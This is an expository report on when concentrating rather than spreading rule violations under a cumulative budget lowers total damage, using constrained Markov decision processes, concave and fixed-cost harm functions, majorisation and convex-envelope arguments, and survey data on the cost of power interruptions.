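# Harms that are lower when violations are concentrated: concave, saturating and fixed-cost damage under cumulative budgets

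## What makes a harm concave, saturating or fixed per incident?

A cumulative budget limits the total amount of violation a system may commit over a long period, rather than the amount in any single act. In reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, engineers use such budgets for robots and vehicles that cannot always obey their safety rules perfectly. The agent can divide the total between occasions in different ways, and the division can change the damage considerably.

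Suppose a town lets a delivery robot exceed the night-time noise limit for 60 minutes a month. The robot could use the whole budget on one night, or make two minutes of excess noise on each of thirty nights. If the harm is waking residents, the thirty short disturbances are far worse, but the unbroken hour may well be worse for the hearing of a night porter who has to stand beside the robot. Which pattern is worse depends on the kind of harm, which the 60-minute budget doesn't specify.

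### The budget and what it adds up

The violation intensity $x$ is the size of a violation in one time step, in the units that the budget counts. In the example the time step is a night and $x$ is the number of minutes over the limit. The harm function $h(x)$ gives the real damage from a violation of intensity $x$, with $h(0) = 0$. Over $T$ steps, a cumulative budget $B$ requires that

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_T \le B,$$

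while the damage, if each step does its harm independently of the others, comes to

$$h(x_1) + h(x_2) + \dots + h(x_T).$$

Only the upper sum appears in the rule. An incident is one unbroken episode of violation, which may last several time steps. A given total of violation is concentrated when it falls in a few large incidents and spread when it falls in many small ones.

Slack is the unused part of the budget. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as $R_t = B - C_t$, the budget minus the cost so far. A robot that has kept quiet for three weeks still has all 60 minutes of its budget. If costs are never negative, slack can't grow, but some definitions of violation allow it to. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) distinguishes two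 of them. Under plain cumulative violation, very safe behaviour later makes up for a large early breach, while the "positive" version counts only the breaches, so later safe behaviour can't offset them.

The standard model of an agent under a budget is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and incurs a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$. Its policy $\pi$, the rule by which it picks actions, should solve

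$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that chance may do while the agent follows $\pi$. The usual reference for the model is Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, where a controller minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The model itself is a little older than the book: Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, had already worked on the version with total expected cost. Many papers discount later costs, and others, such as Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, bound the long-run average cost per step instead of the sum.

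A constraint of this form does not depend on how violations are grouped. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the expected cost as a sum over all pairs of state and action, in which each pair's cost is multiplied by how often the agent visits it. The sum is therefore the same whatever the order of the visits, and whether they come in one run or are scattered over a year.

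Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that runs its task 100 times, incurring no cost in 90 runs and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, within the budget of 25 that they use in their experiments. A steady policy that incurs a cost of 10 in every run has the same mean. A common way of training agents under a budget penalises the gap between mean cost and budget, so it would penalise both policies equally. Tetteh and Fleming classify the bursty policy as unsafe because its worst tenth of runs averages 100. That makes sense if large costs do disproportionate damage. But if any run with a violation, large or small, forces the operator to shut the machine down and inspect it, the bursty policy causes 10 shutdowns and the steady one causes 100.

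A cumulative budget accounts for the shape of the harm only if the cost $c$ already does. Designers choose $c$, and as Kushwaha and colleagues note, it may be an indicator that the agent has entered an unsafe state or a measure of damage. In the walking and running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, the cost is one on every step at which the agent moves too fast and zero otherwise, so a slight excess of speed counts the same as a large one. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) takes the cost to be the amount by which a state exceeds its limit. The indicator gives a total of 1 for one step at 100 units over the limit and 100 for 100 steps at one unit over, while the excess measure gives 100 for both. Each choice is in effect a guess about the shape of the harm. If the designer could set $c$ equal to $h(x)$, the budget would limit the damage itself, but this requires knowing $h$.

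### The familiar case: convex harm

Harm is convex when each further unit of violation does more damage than the last, so that spreading violations out lowers the total. Carbon monoxide is an example. Rowell (2012), in *Allocating Pollution*, points out that the air in most American homes contains between 0.5 and 5 parts per million of the gas, which does no measurable harm, while the quantity from a badly ventilated stove can kill. Breathing a year's worth of the household trace in one evening would be disastrous. Economists have built the same assumption into clean-air policy. According to Goodkind, Coggins and Marshall (2014), in *A Spatial Model of Air Pollution*, the standard view is that the marginal harm to health grows as the air gets dirtier. Kushwaha and colleagues mention robot arms that a single excess of force can damage irreversibly. Saved-up slack is dangerous when harm is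 convex, which is why Tomashevskiy complains that a policy may meet its expected budget and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour.

### Three causes of the opposite case

Harm is concave when each further unit of violation does less damage than the last, so concentrating violations lowers the total. Merging small incidents into a larger one reduces total harm where the average harm per unit of violation, $h(x)/x$, falls as the incident size $x$ grows. At least three different mechanisms can make a burst less harmful than the same amount of violation spread out, and they call for different evidence.

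Some harms have a fixed cost per incident. A wrong number at three in the morning wakes the sleeper whether the call lasts five seconds or five minutes. If every incident does harm $F$ however small it is, and each unit of violation adds a further $a$, then $h(x) = F + ax$ for any $x$ above zero. The average harm per unit is $F/x + a$, which falls steadily as incidents get bigger. $F$ applies once per incident rather than once per time step, so ten separate one-step violations incur it ten times, while an unbroken ten-step violation incurs it once. In practice the harm added to $F$ is often convex, in which case the average falls until incidents reach the least-harm incident size and rises after that. Total harm can then be reduced by merging incidents below that size or splitting incidents well above it.

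Another cause is a ceiling on the damage. Once the whole village knows a secret, telling it again changes nothing. A saturating harm is a concave harm that approaches such a ceiling, after which more violation adds almost nothing. Toxins may behave this way in the body. Goodkind and colleagues report suggestions that they saturate enzyme systems or other cellular processes at fairly small doses, but add that the physiology is poorly understood. Harm at the ceiling can still be severe, as when a poison does no further harm to someone because it has already killed them. Many curves also level off only at the top. Rowell describes "sigmoidal" curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, and then flatten out. Such harms are concave only over the range of intensities where the slope decreases, and Rowell recommends concentrating exposure there and spreading it where the slope increases.

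The remaining cause is habituation, a weaker response to a harm because it has recently occurred. People who move in next to a railway, for example, often stop noticing the trains. A single curve $h(x)$ can't describe this, because the damage from tonight's noise depends on last night's. One can write the damage as $h(x_t)$ multiplied by a factor that depends on recent violations. The factor is below one for habituation and above one for sensitisation, where recent exposure makes the response stronger, as when someone has already listened to a dripping tap for an hour. If habituation wears off in quiet periods, small violations at long, even intervals are the worst pattern, because the victim recovers the full response before each one. A CMDP can represent this only if the designer includes the recent history in the state.

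### What exactly is concentrated

An agent can concentrate violations in three ways, and arguments about concentration go wrong when people confuse them. Let $x_{t,i}$ be the violation that falls on victim $i$ in time step $t$, and let the budget limit the sum over all steps and victims. The agent can make a single $x_{t,i}$ large by concentrating intensity in one step, keep each $x_{t,i}$ small but bring the incidents closer together in time, or direct the violations at fewer victims. None of these changes the budgeted total.

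A harm can be concave in one of these respects and convex in another. The robot's budget, for example, could count loudness as well as minutes. Louder noise probably does disproportionately more damage to the ear, so harm is convex in intensity. Two bursts ten minutes apart may do little more damage than one, because the residents are already awake, so harm is concave when incidents are close together. Sending the robot down the same street every night may be better or worse than varying its route, because the residents may get used to the noise or may lose so much sleep over time that they fall ill.

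The published evidence usually covers only one kind of concentration: among people, across places or over time. Rowell's "bunching" and "spreading" describe how harm is distributed among people. In an invented example with three units of a pollutant and three men, a curve that levels off gives a total harm of 12 if each man takes one unit and 7 if one man takes all three. Goodkind and colleagues model pollution across places and find that if the curve for fine particles in the air is concave, cleaning the places that are already cleanest reduces risk the most. Their model uses annual average concentrations, so it can be used to compare places, but not to judge whether a town would do better to take its whole year's pollution in one week. A regulator who used a concave curve between towns to justify a burst in time would have no measurement to support the decision. Concentrating harm on fewer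 people also raises a question of fairness that concentrating it in time need not raise.

### A warning about "supralinear"

The sources use "supralinear" in opposite senses. Epidemiologists use it for a concave curve. Goodkind and colleagues treat it as a synonym for strictly concave, and *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, the review that updates the evidence behind the World Health Organization's air-quality guidelines, applies it to European and Canadian results in which risk climbs more steeply at low concentrations. *Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure*, an overview of research by the Health Effects Institute, uses it the same way for the curve at low pollution levels. In Rowell's law article, "supralinear" means convex, with each unit doing twice the harm of the one before, and "sublinear" means concave.

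Both usages have some logic. A concave curve lies above the straight line between its end points, and a convex curve grows faster than a straight line would. But someone who applied the law article's recommendation to the epidemiology because the words matched would spread what ought to be concentrated. The word "linear" can also mislead. Goodkind and colleagues take two curves from an earlier study of fine particles and mortality, which had fitted both to the same data. That study called one of them "linear" because the logarithm of the risk rises in a straight line with concentration, but the risk itself follows a convex curve. The other curve was concave and fitted slightly better. This report uses only "convex" and "concave" for these shapes from here on, because they describe the plotted harm directly and mean the same thing in every field.

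## When does concentrating violations lower total damage?

Suppose that the delivery robot is certain to use its whole monthly budget. The problem is then to divide a fixed total $B$ between $T$ time steps so that the damage is as small as possible:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \; h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + \dots + x_T = B, \quad x_t \ge 0.$$

Here the violations must sum to exactly $B$, although a real budget is an upper limit. Under an upper limit, the least harmful plan is usually not to violate, which leaves nothing to divide. Fixing the sum separates how the violations are arranged from their total amount, which depends on what the agent gains by violating. Until the discussion of habituation below, the harm from each step is independent of the other steps, and each step with a violation counts as a separate incident.

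### Moving violation from one step to another

Take two steps with violations of 5 and 3, and move one unit from the smaller to the larger, which leaves 6 and 2. If harm is concave, the unit does less damage on top of the 5 than it did on top of the 2, so the total can't rise. *Variance Inequalities for Transformed Fréchet Means in Hadamard Spaces* (2023), a paper about generalised averages, has a short proof that works for any two sizes. Both 5 and 3 lie between 2 and 6, so each is a weighted average of them: 5 is three quarters of 6 plus one quarter of 2, and 3 is one quarter of 6 plus three quarters of 2. A concave function at a weighted average is at least the weighted average of its values, so

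$$h(5) \ge \tfrac34 h(6) + \tfrac14 h(2), \qquad h(3) \ge \tfrac14 h(6) + \tfrac34 h(2).$$

Adding the two lines gives $h(5) + h(3) \ge h(6) + h(2)$, so moving one unit from the smaller step to the larger does not increase total damage. Repeating such moves empties one step after another until the whole total is in a single step. A single burst therefore does the least damage possible when the harm is concave.

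For a convex harm the inequalities run the other way, and the total falls as the steps become more equal. Jensen's inequality compares any schedule directly with the even one. For convex $h$,

$$\frac{h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_T)}{T} \;\ge\; h\!\left(\frac{B}{T}\right).$$

Multiplying by $T$ shows that when $h$ is convex, no schedule does less damage than $T\,h(B/T)$, the damage from equal violations in every step. When $h$ is concave, the inequality reverses, so spreading violations equally does the most damage. If $h$ is a straight line through the origin, every schedule does the same damage.

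Suppose $x$ units of violation in one step cause damage $h(x) = \sqrt{x}$, with a budget of $B = 16$ units over $T = 16$ steps. Using one unit in every step causes total damage of $16 \times 1 = 16$, while using all 16 in one step causes $\sqrt{16} = 4$. If a rule also forbids more than 4 units in any step, the least damaging way to use the whole budget is four steps of 4 units, which cause $4 \times 2 = 8$. In general, $k$ equal incidents cause total damage of $4\sqrt{k}$, so the cap doubles the minimum damage by forcing four incidents instead of one.

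The saving from concentration varies with the curve. Niculescu (2025), in *Old and New on Strongly Subadditive/Superadditive Functions*, lists several concave functions that could serve as harm functions, among them $\log(1+x)$, which flattens but never stops rising, and $1 - e^{-x}$, which saturates at 1. The same 16 units give these totals:

| Harm function | Sixteen steps of 1 | One step of 16 |
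|---|---|---|
| $x$ (a straight line) | 16 | 16 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 16 | 4 |
| $\log(1+x)$ | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| $1 - e^{-x}$ | 10.1 | 1.0 |

The benefit of concentrating violations also depends on the size of the budget. With a total of 0.16 instead of 16, the saturating harm is 0.159 when spread over sixteen steps and 0.148 in one burst, a reduction of 7 per cent. The reduction is small because violations of this size stay on the steep, nearly straight beginning of the curve, so an operator can have little reason to care how they are distributed even when the harm is concave everywhere.

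### Comparing schedules in between

Most real schedules are neither perfectly even nor a single burst. Mathematicians compare them using majorisation, which gives "more concentrated" a precise meaning. One schedule majorises another if both have the same total and, for every $k$, the first schedule's $k$ largest entries add up to at least as much as the second's (Simon, 2023, *A Tale of Three Coauthors*). For example, $(10, 4, 2)$ majorises $(8, 4, 4)$ because both add up to 16, the largest entries are 10 and 8, and the two largest add up to 14 and 12.

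Karamata's inequality covers all such pairs. If $x$ majorises $y$, then for every continuous concave $h$

$$h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_n) \;\le\; h(y_1) + \dots + h(y_n),$$

and for convex $h$ the sign reverses. Jensen's inequality is the special case in which $y$ is the even schedule, which every other schedule with the same total majorises. The name comes from a paper that Karamata published in 1932, although Simon points out that Schur in 1923 and Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 had already stated the result or others that imply it.

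By Karamata's converse, if neither of two schedules majorises the other, some concave harms are lower under the first and others are lower under the second. A regulator choosing between two such schedules would therefore need to know the actual harm curve, not only that it is concave. For example, neither $(8, 4, 4)$ nor $(7, 7, 2)$ majorises the other, because $(8, 4, 4)$ has the bigger largest entry, but its two largest entries add up to only 12, against 14 in $(7, 7, 2)$. Under the square-root harm, the total is 6.83 for $(8, 4, 4)$ and 6.71 for $(7, 7, 2)$. If harm instead rises by one per unit up to a ceiling of 7, the totals are 15 and 16.

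Simon and the mathematician José Madrid found a quick test for the easier cases. When each schedule is sorted from largest to smallest, one majorises the other if its entries are larger up to some position and no larger after it. The pair $(8, 4, 4)$ and $(7, 7, 2)$ fails this test because the first schedule is larger in the first and third positions but smaller in the second.

### Why the minimum lies at a corner

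With three time steps, the possible schedules form a triangle. Each corner puts all of $B$ into one step, and every other schedule is a weighted average of the corners. When $h$ is concave, total damage is a concave function of the schedule, so the damage from any schedule is at least the same weighted average of the damage at the corners. No schedule can therefore do less damage than the least damaging corner. The same argument holds for any number of steps, and for any concave function on a bounded region where every point is a weighted average of the corners.

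A cap of $m$ units per step replaces the old corners with new ones. At each new corner, every step is either empty or at the cap, except for at most one that takes the remainder. (If two steps both lay strictly between 0 and $m$, we could move a little violation between them in either direction, so the schedule would be the midpoint of two others and not a corner.) Under a concave harm, total damage is therefore lowest when violations reach the cap as often as the budget allows, with any remainder in one other step. In the square-root example, a cap of 5 leads to three steps of 5 and one of 1, for total damage of 7.7.

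### Falling average harm is enough

Concavity is more than merging requires. Suppose only that the average harm $h(x)/x$ does not rise as $x$ grows. Two incidents of sizes $x$ and $y$ are each smaller than the merged incident, so each has at least as high an average:

$$h(x) = x\,\frac{h(x)}{x} \ge x\,\frac{h(x+y)}{x+y}, \qquad h(y) = y\,\frac{h(y)}{y} \ge y\,\frac{h(x+y)}{x+y}.$$

Adding these gives $h(x) + h(y) \ge h(x+y)$, so the merged incident does no more damage than the two separate ones. The same argument applies to a whole schedule. If no size below $B$ has a lower average than $B$, then $h(x_t) \ge x_t\,h(B)/B$ for every step, and summing over the steps shows that no schedule does less damage than $h(B)$.

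A function is called subadditive if $h(x+y) \le h(x) + h(y)$. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, defines a natural monopoly as a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. The same inequality applies to harm, with incidents in place of firms and damage in place of cost. Joskow's first example is a fixed cost plus a constant cost per unit, $F + cq$, where average cost keeps falling as output grows. He rejects definitions of natural monopoly that require falling marginal cost, which corresponds to concave harm. Average cost can fall even while marginal cost rises, because the fixed cost is spread over more units.

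If an incident of size $x > 0$ causes damage $h(x) = 4 + x^2$, and $h(0) = 0$, then two incidents of size 1 cause total damage of $5 + 5 = 10$, while one incident of size 2 causes only 8. Merging the two therefore lowers the damage, but shifting only half a unit from one to the other raises it to 10.5. As the smaller incident shrinks further, the total rises towards 12, then drops to 8 when that incident disappears and its fixed damage of 4 is removed. An engineer who tested only small shifts would conclude that concentration increases damage.

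Violations that nobody can remove cause a related difficulty. Suppose that one unit of violation is unavoidable in each of two steps, and that the agent has two more units to place. Putting one in each step costs $h(2) + h(2) = 16$, while putting both in the same step costs $h(3) + h(1) = 18$. The agent has already incurred the fixed cost in both steps, and the rising part of the harm decides the matter. Niculescu studies a stronger property that excludes this reversal:

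$$h(x+y+z) + h(z) \;\le\; h(x+z) + h(y+z),$$

where $z$ plays the part of the unavoidable violation. He proves that a continuous function on the non-negative numbers is subadditive and also satisfies this inequality exactly when it is concave and $h(0) \ge 0$. Falling average harm thus justifies merging whole incidents, while concavity also justifies moving part of an incident, or adding to steps that already contain some violation.

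### A fixed cost plus rising harm

The function $4 + x^2$ belongs to a family that describes many harms at least roughly, $h(x) = F + ax^2$ for $x$ above zero, where $F$ is the fixed per-incident cost and $a$ sets how fast the rest grows. Its average is

$$\frac{h(x)}{x} = \frac{F}{x} + ax.$$

The first term falls with size and the second rises. The slope of the average is $-F/x^2 + a$, which is zero at

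$$x^* = \sqrt{F/a}.$$

This is the least-harm incident size, and the average there is $2\sqrt{Fa}$. Warehouse managers use the same square-root rule to decide how much stock to order at a time, because every order has a fixed charge and a larger order costs more to store.

With $F = 4$ and $a = 1$, the least-harm size is 2. A total of 20 could fall in these ways, provided there are enough time steps:

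| Incidents | Size of each | Total damage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 404 |
| 20 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 404 |

Incidents of $r$ times the least-harm size cause $(r + 1/r)/2$ times the minimum total damage, so being too large or too small by the same factor does equal harm. Incidents of half or double the best size add 25 per cent, and a tenfold error in either direction multiplies the damage by about five. A rough estimate of $x^*$ is good enough for many purposes, but a rule of always merging or always spreading violations can be badly wrong.

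When the total is not a multiple of $x^*$, the best plan still uses equal incidents, because the $ax^2$ part is convex. Splitting the total into $n+1$ incidents does less harm than splitting it into $n$ once the total exceeds $x^*\sqrt{n(n+1)}$. A single incident therefore does the least harm up to a total of about $1.41x^*$, even though average harm starts rising at $x^*$. Joskow finds the same limit in his second example, where cost is $1 + q^2$. A single firm's average cost is lowest at an output of 1, but one firm remains cheaper than two up to an output of $\sqrt{2}$. Falling average harm is therefore sufficient but not necessary for merging to help.

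These totals also depend on every violating step being a separate incident. If consecutive steps form one incident and incur $F$ only once, the agent can do less damage with one long, mild incident. Twenty consecutive steps of size 1 would then cause total damage of $4 + 20 = 24$, far below the 80 in the table. A long incident keeps the squared term small without incurring the fixed cost repeatedly.

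### A threshold and then a ceiling

Other harms are absent up to a threshold and reach their full extent above it. Suppose that violations up to 1 are harmless and any violation above 1 does 5 units of damage, however large it is. With $B = 20$ over ten steps, spreading the violations evenly puts 2 units in each step and does 50 units of damage in total. Nine steps of 1 and a single step of 11 do only 5. No schedule can do less damage, because ten harmless steps can hold only 10 of the 20 units, so at least one step has to exceed the threshold.

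A single burst of 20 also causes damage of 5 here, but only because damage stays constant above the threshold. If each unit above the threshold added another 0.1, the burst would cause damage of 6.9, while nine steps of 1 and one of 11 would cause 6. The best plan uses the full harmless allowance in most steps and puts the rest into one.

If the budget is cut to 10, spreading it evenly puts 1 unit in every step and does no damage, while a burst still causes damage of 5. Spreading is therefore better under this budget, although a large burst is better under the larger one with the same harm function. The best pattern depends on both the harm function and the average intensity $B/T$.

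### The general method: the lower convex envelope

One construction covers all these shapes. Draw the graph of $h$ from zero to the largest intensity that a single step may have, and imagine a string stretched tight underneath it from end to end. The string traces the lower convex envelope $\hat h$, the largest convex function that lies nowhere above $h$. Since $\hat h$ is convex, Jensen's inequality applies to it, and every schedule satisfies

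$$h(x_1) + \dots + h(x_T) \;\ge\; \hat h(x_1) + \dots + \hat h(x_T) \;\ge\; T\,\hat h(B/T).$$

This gives a lower limit on the damage, and the picture also shows how to get close to it. If the string touches the graph at the average intensity $B/T$, spreading the violations evenly is best. Otherwise, the string runs straight below the graph between two points of contact, $u$ and $v$, and the best plan gives some steps intensity $u$ and the rest intensity $v$, in the proportion that makes the total $B$.

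For the square root, the string runs straight from zero to the largest permitted size, so the plan uses only empty steps and full ones. If only the budget of 16 caps the step size, the string has a slope of $4/16$, and sixteen steps at an average of 1 give a limit of 4. With a cap of 4, the slope is $2/4$ and the limit is 8. Both limits match the totals found earlier.

For $4 + x^2$, the string runs straight from the origin to the curve at size 2, the size with the least harm per unit, and then follows the curve. If the average per step is below 2, total harm is therefore lowest with incidents of size 2 and empty steps between them. But if the agent has only five steps for its 20 units, the average is 4, where the string lies on the curve, so five equal incidents give the lowest total harm, 100.

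Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, describe the envelope for S-shaped curves, which are convex at first and then concave, like the "sigmoidal" harms that Rowell discusses. The envelope follows the curve up to some point $w$ in the convex part, then runs straight to the upper end. Bisection locates $w$ by repeatedly halving the interval in which it can lie. Total harm is lowest when some steps have mild violations of size $w$ and the others have the largest permitted violation, unless the average violation is below $w$, in which case even spreading is best.

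The proportions may not give a whole number of steps at each point of contact. In the threshold example, the points of contact are 1 and 20, and ten steps with a total of 20 would need about half a step at 20. Instead, one step has size 11 and the other nine have size 1, so the minimum damage is 5, above the string's limit of 2.6. With 190 steps and a total of 380, ten steps at 20 and 180 at 1 fit exactly. The damage is then 50, equal to the limit, while even spreading causes damage of 950.

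Udell and Boyd prove that this rounding loss stays small. For a single budget, the true minimum exceeds the envelope's limit by at most the largest gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ in one step, however many steps there are. If the steps have different harm functions, the bound uses the largest gap among them. Each additional simultaneous budget can add one more step's gap. Older versions of the result, which rest on the Shapley–Folkman theorem about sums of nonconvex sets, include one more step's gap in the bound. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) restates the theorem and a similar bound that again depends on the number of constraints, not the number of terms. For a system that acts thousands of times a month under two or three budgets, the loss is negligible unless a single step can do a large share of the damage.

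A schedule that minimizes the convex envelope of a harm can still cause much more real harm than necessary. Udell and Boyd illustrate this with items that each cause a harm of 1 unless they receive a full unit of some resource. With 100 items and 99.5 units, giving every item 0.995 minimizes the envelope, but every item falls short, so the real harm is 100. Filling 99 items and giving the last one the remaining half unit reduces the harm to 1. Their remedy is to choose a corner among the schedules that minimize the envelope, where the earlier argument about triangles applies again. A designer who replaces a complicated harm with its convex envelope and then spreads violations evenly could choose a similarly bad schedule.

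### When the order of incidents matters

Everything so far gives the same total whatever order the steps come in. Habituation breaks that assumption. Suppose a first incident costs 1 and each further incident in quick succession costs half the one before. Ten incidents then cost

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{512} \approx 2,$$

while ten incidents far enough apart for a full recovery cost 10.

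To describe partial recovery, a model needs a memory. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built one for pleasures that fade with repetition, such as hearing a song again and again. Each item has a satiation level $s_t$, which rises whenever the system offers the item and decays otherwise. Leaving out the random noise that they also include,

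$$s_t = \gamma\,(s_{t-1} + u_{t-1}),$$

where $u_{t-1}$ is 1 if the item appeared in the previous step and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that survives from one step to the next. The pleasure from the item at time $t$ is $b - \lambda s_t$, with $b$ the pleasure of a fresh encounter and $\lambda$ the strength of the effect.

The same equations can describe harm if $b$ stands for the damage that an incident does to a rested victim. With $b = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = \tfrac12$, consecutive incidents cost 1, ½, ¼ and so on, exactly the halving sequence above. Changing the sign of $\lambda$ turns habituation into sensitisation, because recent incidents then add to the damage. Ten incidents give these totals:

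| Timing of the ten incidents | Habituation ($\lambda = 1$) | Sensitisation ($\lambda = -1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Every second step | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Every fourth step | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Too far apart to interact | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Under habituation, a single quiet step between incidents removes more than half of the reduction in damage from concentrating them. The incidents therefore have to be close together relative to the victim's recovery time, and a schedule that looks like a burst on a monthly chart may be too spread out to benefit. Under sensitisation, damage is lowest when incidents are as far apart as possible. The table shows only a mild penalty for concentrating them because the sensitised response in this model levels off at twice the fresh one. If each incident in quick succession did twice the damage of the one before, ten would do 1,023 times the damage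 of the first.

Habituation can also make total damage lowest when violations are close together in time but individually small. Suppose a fresh violation of size $x$ does damage $x^2$, each further violation of the same size in quick succession does half the damage of the one before, and the sizes add up to 10. Then one violation of size 10 does 100 damage, ten well-separated violations of size 1 do 10, and ten violations of size 1 in quick succession do about 2.

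The choice of victim has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues prove that when all items have the same parameters and the system must offer one at each step, rotating through them in a fixed cycle gives the most total pleasure. Rotation gives each item the most time to recover, so it is the most damaging schedule for a habituating harm. With the table's parameters, ten incidents that alternate between two households cause total damage of 7.6, compared with 2.0 for ten in a row at the same household. Under sensitisation, alternating causes 12.4 and repeating causes 18.0, so rotation is the least harmful schedule.

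## What do harms with a fixed cost per incident look like?

The formulas so far used an invented number for the fixed cost $F$. For power cuts, we have real figures. Researchers have asked thousands of customers what a single interruption costs them, and utilities keep separate records of how many interruptions their customers suffer and how long they last. These data show how large a per-incident cost can be and how much of the benefit of concentration it explains.

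### Minutes lost and interruptions suffered

Regulators commonly judge an electricity supply by two yearly figures. The System Average Interruption Duration Index, or SAIDI, is the number of minutes that the average customer spends without power. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index, or SAIFI, is the number of interruptions that the average customer suffers. If interruption $j$ cuts off $n_j$ customers for $d_j$ minutes, and the utility serves $N$ customers, then

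$$\text{SAIDI} = \frac{\sum_j n_j d_j}{N}, \qquad \text{SAIFI} = \frac{\sum_j n_j}{N}.$$

In a town of 1,000 customers, a fault that cuts off 500 of them for an hour adds 30 minutes to SAIDI and 0.5 to SAIFI. A yearly limit on SAIDI is a cumulative budget that treats minutes of interruption as the violation, while SAIFI counts incidents.

Under IEEE 1366, the usual American standard, SAIDI and SAIFI both leave out interruptions of five minutes or less. These are classed as "momentary" and counted in a separate index, MAIFI. A customer could lose power for five minutes 288 times, 24 hours in all, without adding to either SAIDI or SAIFI.

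### What one interruption costs

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs an online calculator of what power interruptions cost customers, which utilities use when they decide how much to spend on reliability. To update it, the laboratory and the consultancy Resource Innovations surveyed customers in 24 American service territories between 2022 and 2024. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) reports results from 3,026 valid household responses and 3,874 from non-residential customers, mostly businesses but also schools and public bodies. A second round added utilities in California and Missouri. *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) re-estimates the costs from the enlarged sample of 4,156 households and 5,287 other customers.

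The researchers asked each respondent about three of four durations, chosen at random: up to five minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 24 hours. Businesses first itemised their losses from one unexpected interruption on a summer weekday, then estimated how the total would change in the other cases. Most of what a household loses in a short interruption is convenience, which has no invoice, so the researchers asked households whether they would pay a stated price for a backup service that prevented the interruption. They then fitted equations that predict the cost from the duration and the type of customer. The average costs per interruption are:

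| Duration | Non-residential, 2025 version | Non-residential, 2026 version | The same per hour | Households, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $609 | $548 | $6,576 | $1.83 |
| 2 hours | $2,839 | $3,571 | $1,786 | $10.91 |
| 8 hours | $6,172 | $7,708 | $964 | $26.62 |
| 24 hours | $12,646 | $13,878 | $578 | $56.66 |

The 2025 version is in dollars of 2023 and the 2026 version in dollars of 2025. In both, the cost per hour falls all the way from five minutes to a day, so a business that is going to lose 24 hours of power in a year does best to lose them all at once. If the costs of separate interruptions simply add up, the totals for one average business are:

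| How 24 hours are lost | Minutes in SAIDI | Interruptions in SAIFI | Cost, 2025 version | Cost, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interruption of 24 hours | 1,440 | 1 | $12,646 | $13,878 |
| Three of 8 hours | 1,440 | 3 | $18,516 | $23,124 |
| Twelve of 2 hours | 1,440 | 12 | $34,068 | $42,852 |
| 288 of 5 minutes | 0 | 0 | $175,392 | $157,824 |

SAIDI is the same in the first three rows, although the third costs about three times as much as the first. Both indices omit the pattern in the last row, which is the most expensive.

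One reason to treat momentary interruptions leniently is that they can prevent long outages. Utilities install switches that cut the power briefly and restore it automatically, so a branch brushing a line causes only a flicker. At the 2026 figures, a switch that prevents one 2-hour interruption is worth having as long as it causes no more than six momentary ones. A utility that tracked only SAIDI and SAIFI could not tell when a switch was causing more than that.

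The five-minute figure is the least certain in the table. The raw survey average for a momentary interruption is $1,001, nearly double the $548 from the fitted equations. Using the raw average would raise the last total to about $288,000. For the other three durations, the raw and fitted averages differ by about 7 per cent at most. The ranking of the four patterns is the same either way.

### How much of the saving comes from the fixed cost?

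Larsen and colleagues define the cost to a business as lost production plus extra expenses caused by the interruption, minus any savings. These components depend on duration in different ways. Restarting a production line takes labour and materials even if the power fails for only a few seconds. Lost sales and fuel for a backup generator grow by the hour, partly offset by savings on wages and raw materials. *New Customer Damage Function Calculator Estimates Costs of an Electric Grid Outage*, an announcement from the American renewable-energy laboratory NREL, lists perishable food among the losses. A cold room can usually keep food safe for a while, and once the food has spoiled, a longer interruption doesn't add to that loss.

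Suppose a bakery pays $200 to reset its oven after each power cut, loses $50 an hour in sales, and loses $600 of cream if the power is off for more than an hour. A single 24-hour cut costs it $2,000. Twelve 2-hour cuts cost $10,800, because the bakery loses the cream each time. Twenty-four one-hour cuts cost only $6,000, because no cream spoils, but 288 five-minute cuts cost $58,800, nearly all of it for resetting the oven. A loss that occurs only after a delay can therefore make merging incidents more harmful over part of the range, even when a single long incident does the least harm.

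The survey results suggest that the immediate fixed cost explains at most about a fifth of the $28,974 difference in cost between twelve 2-hour interruptions and a single 24-hour one. An average business loses at most $548 at the instant the power fails, since that is the cost of the first five minutes. Twelve interruptions incur this loss eleven more times than one does, which adds at most $6,028. With the raw survey averages, the immediate fixed cost explains at most two fifths of the difference.

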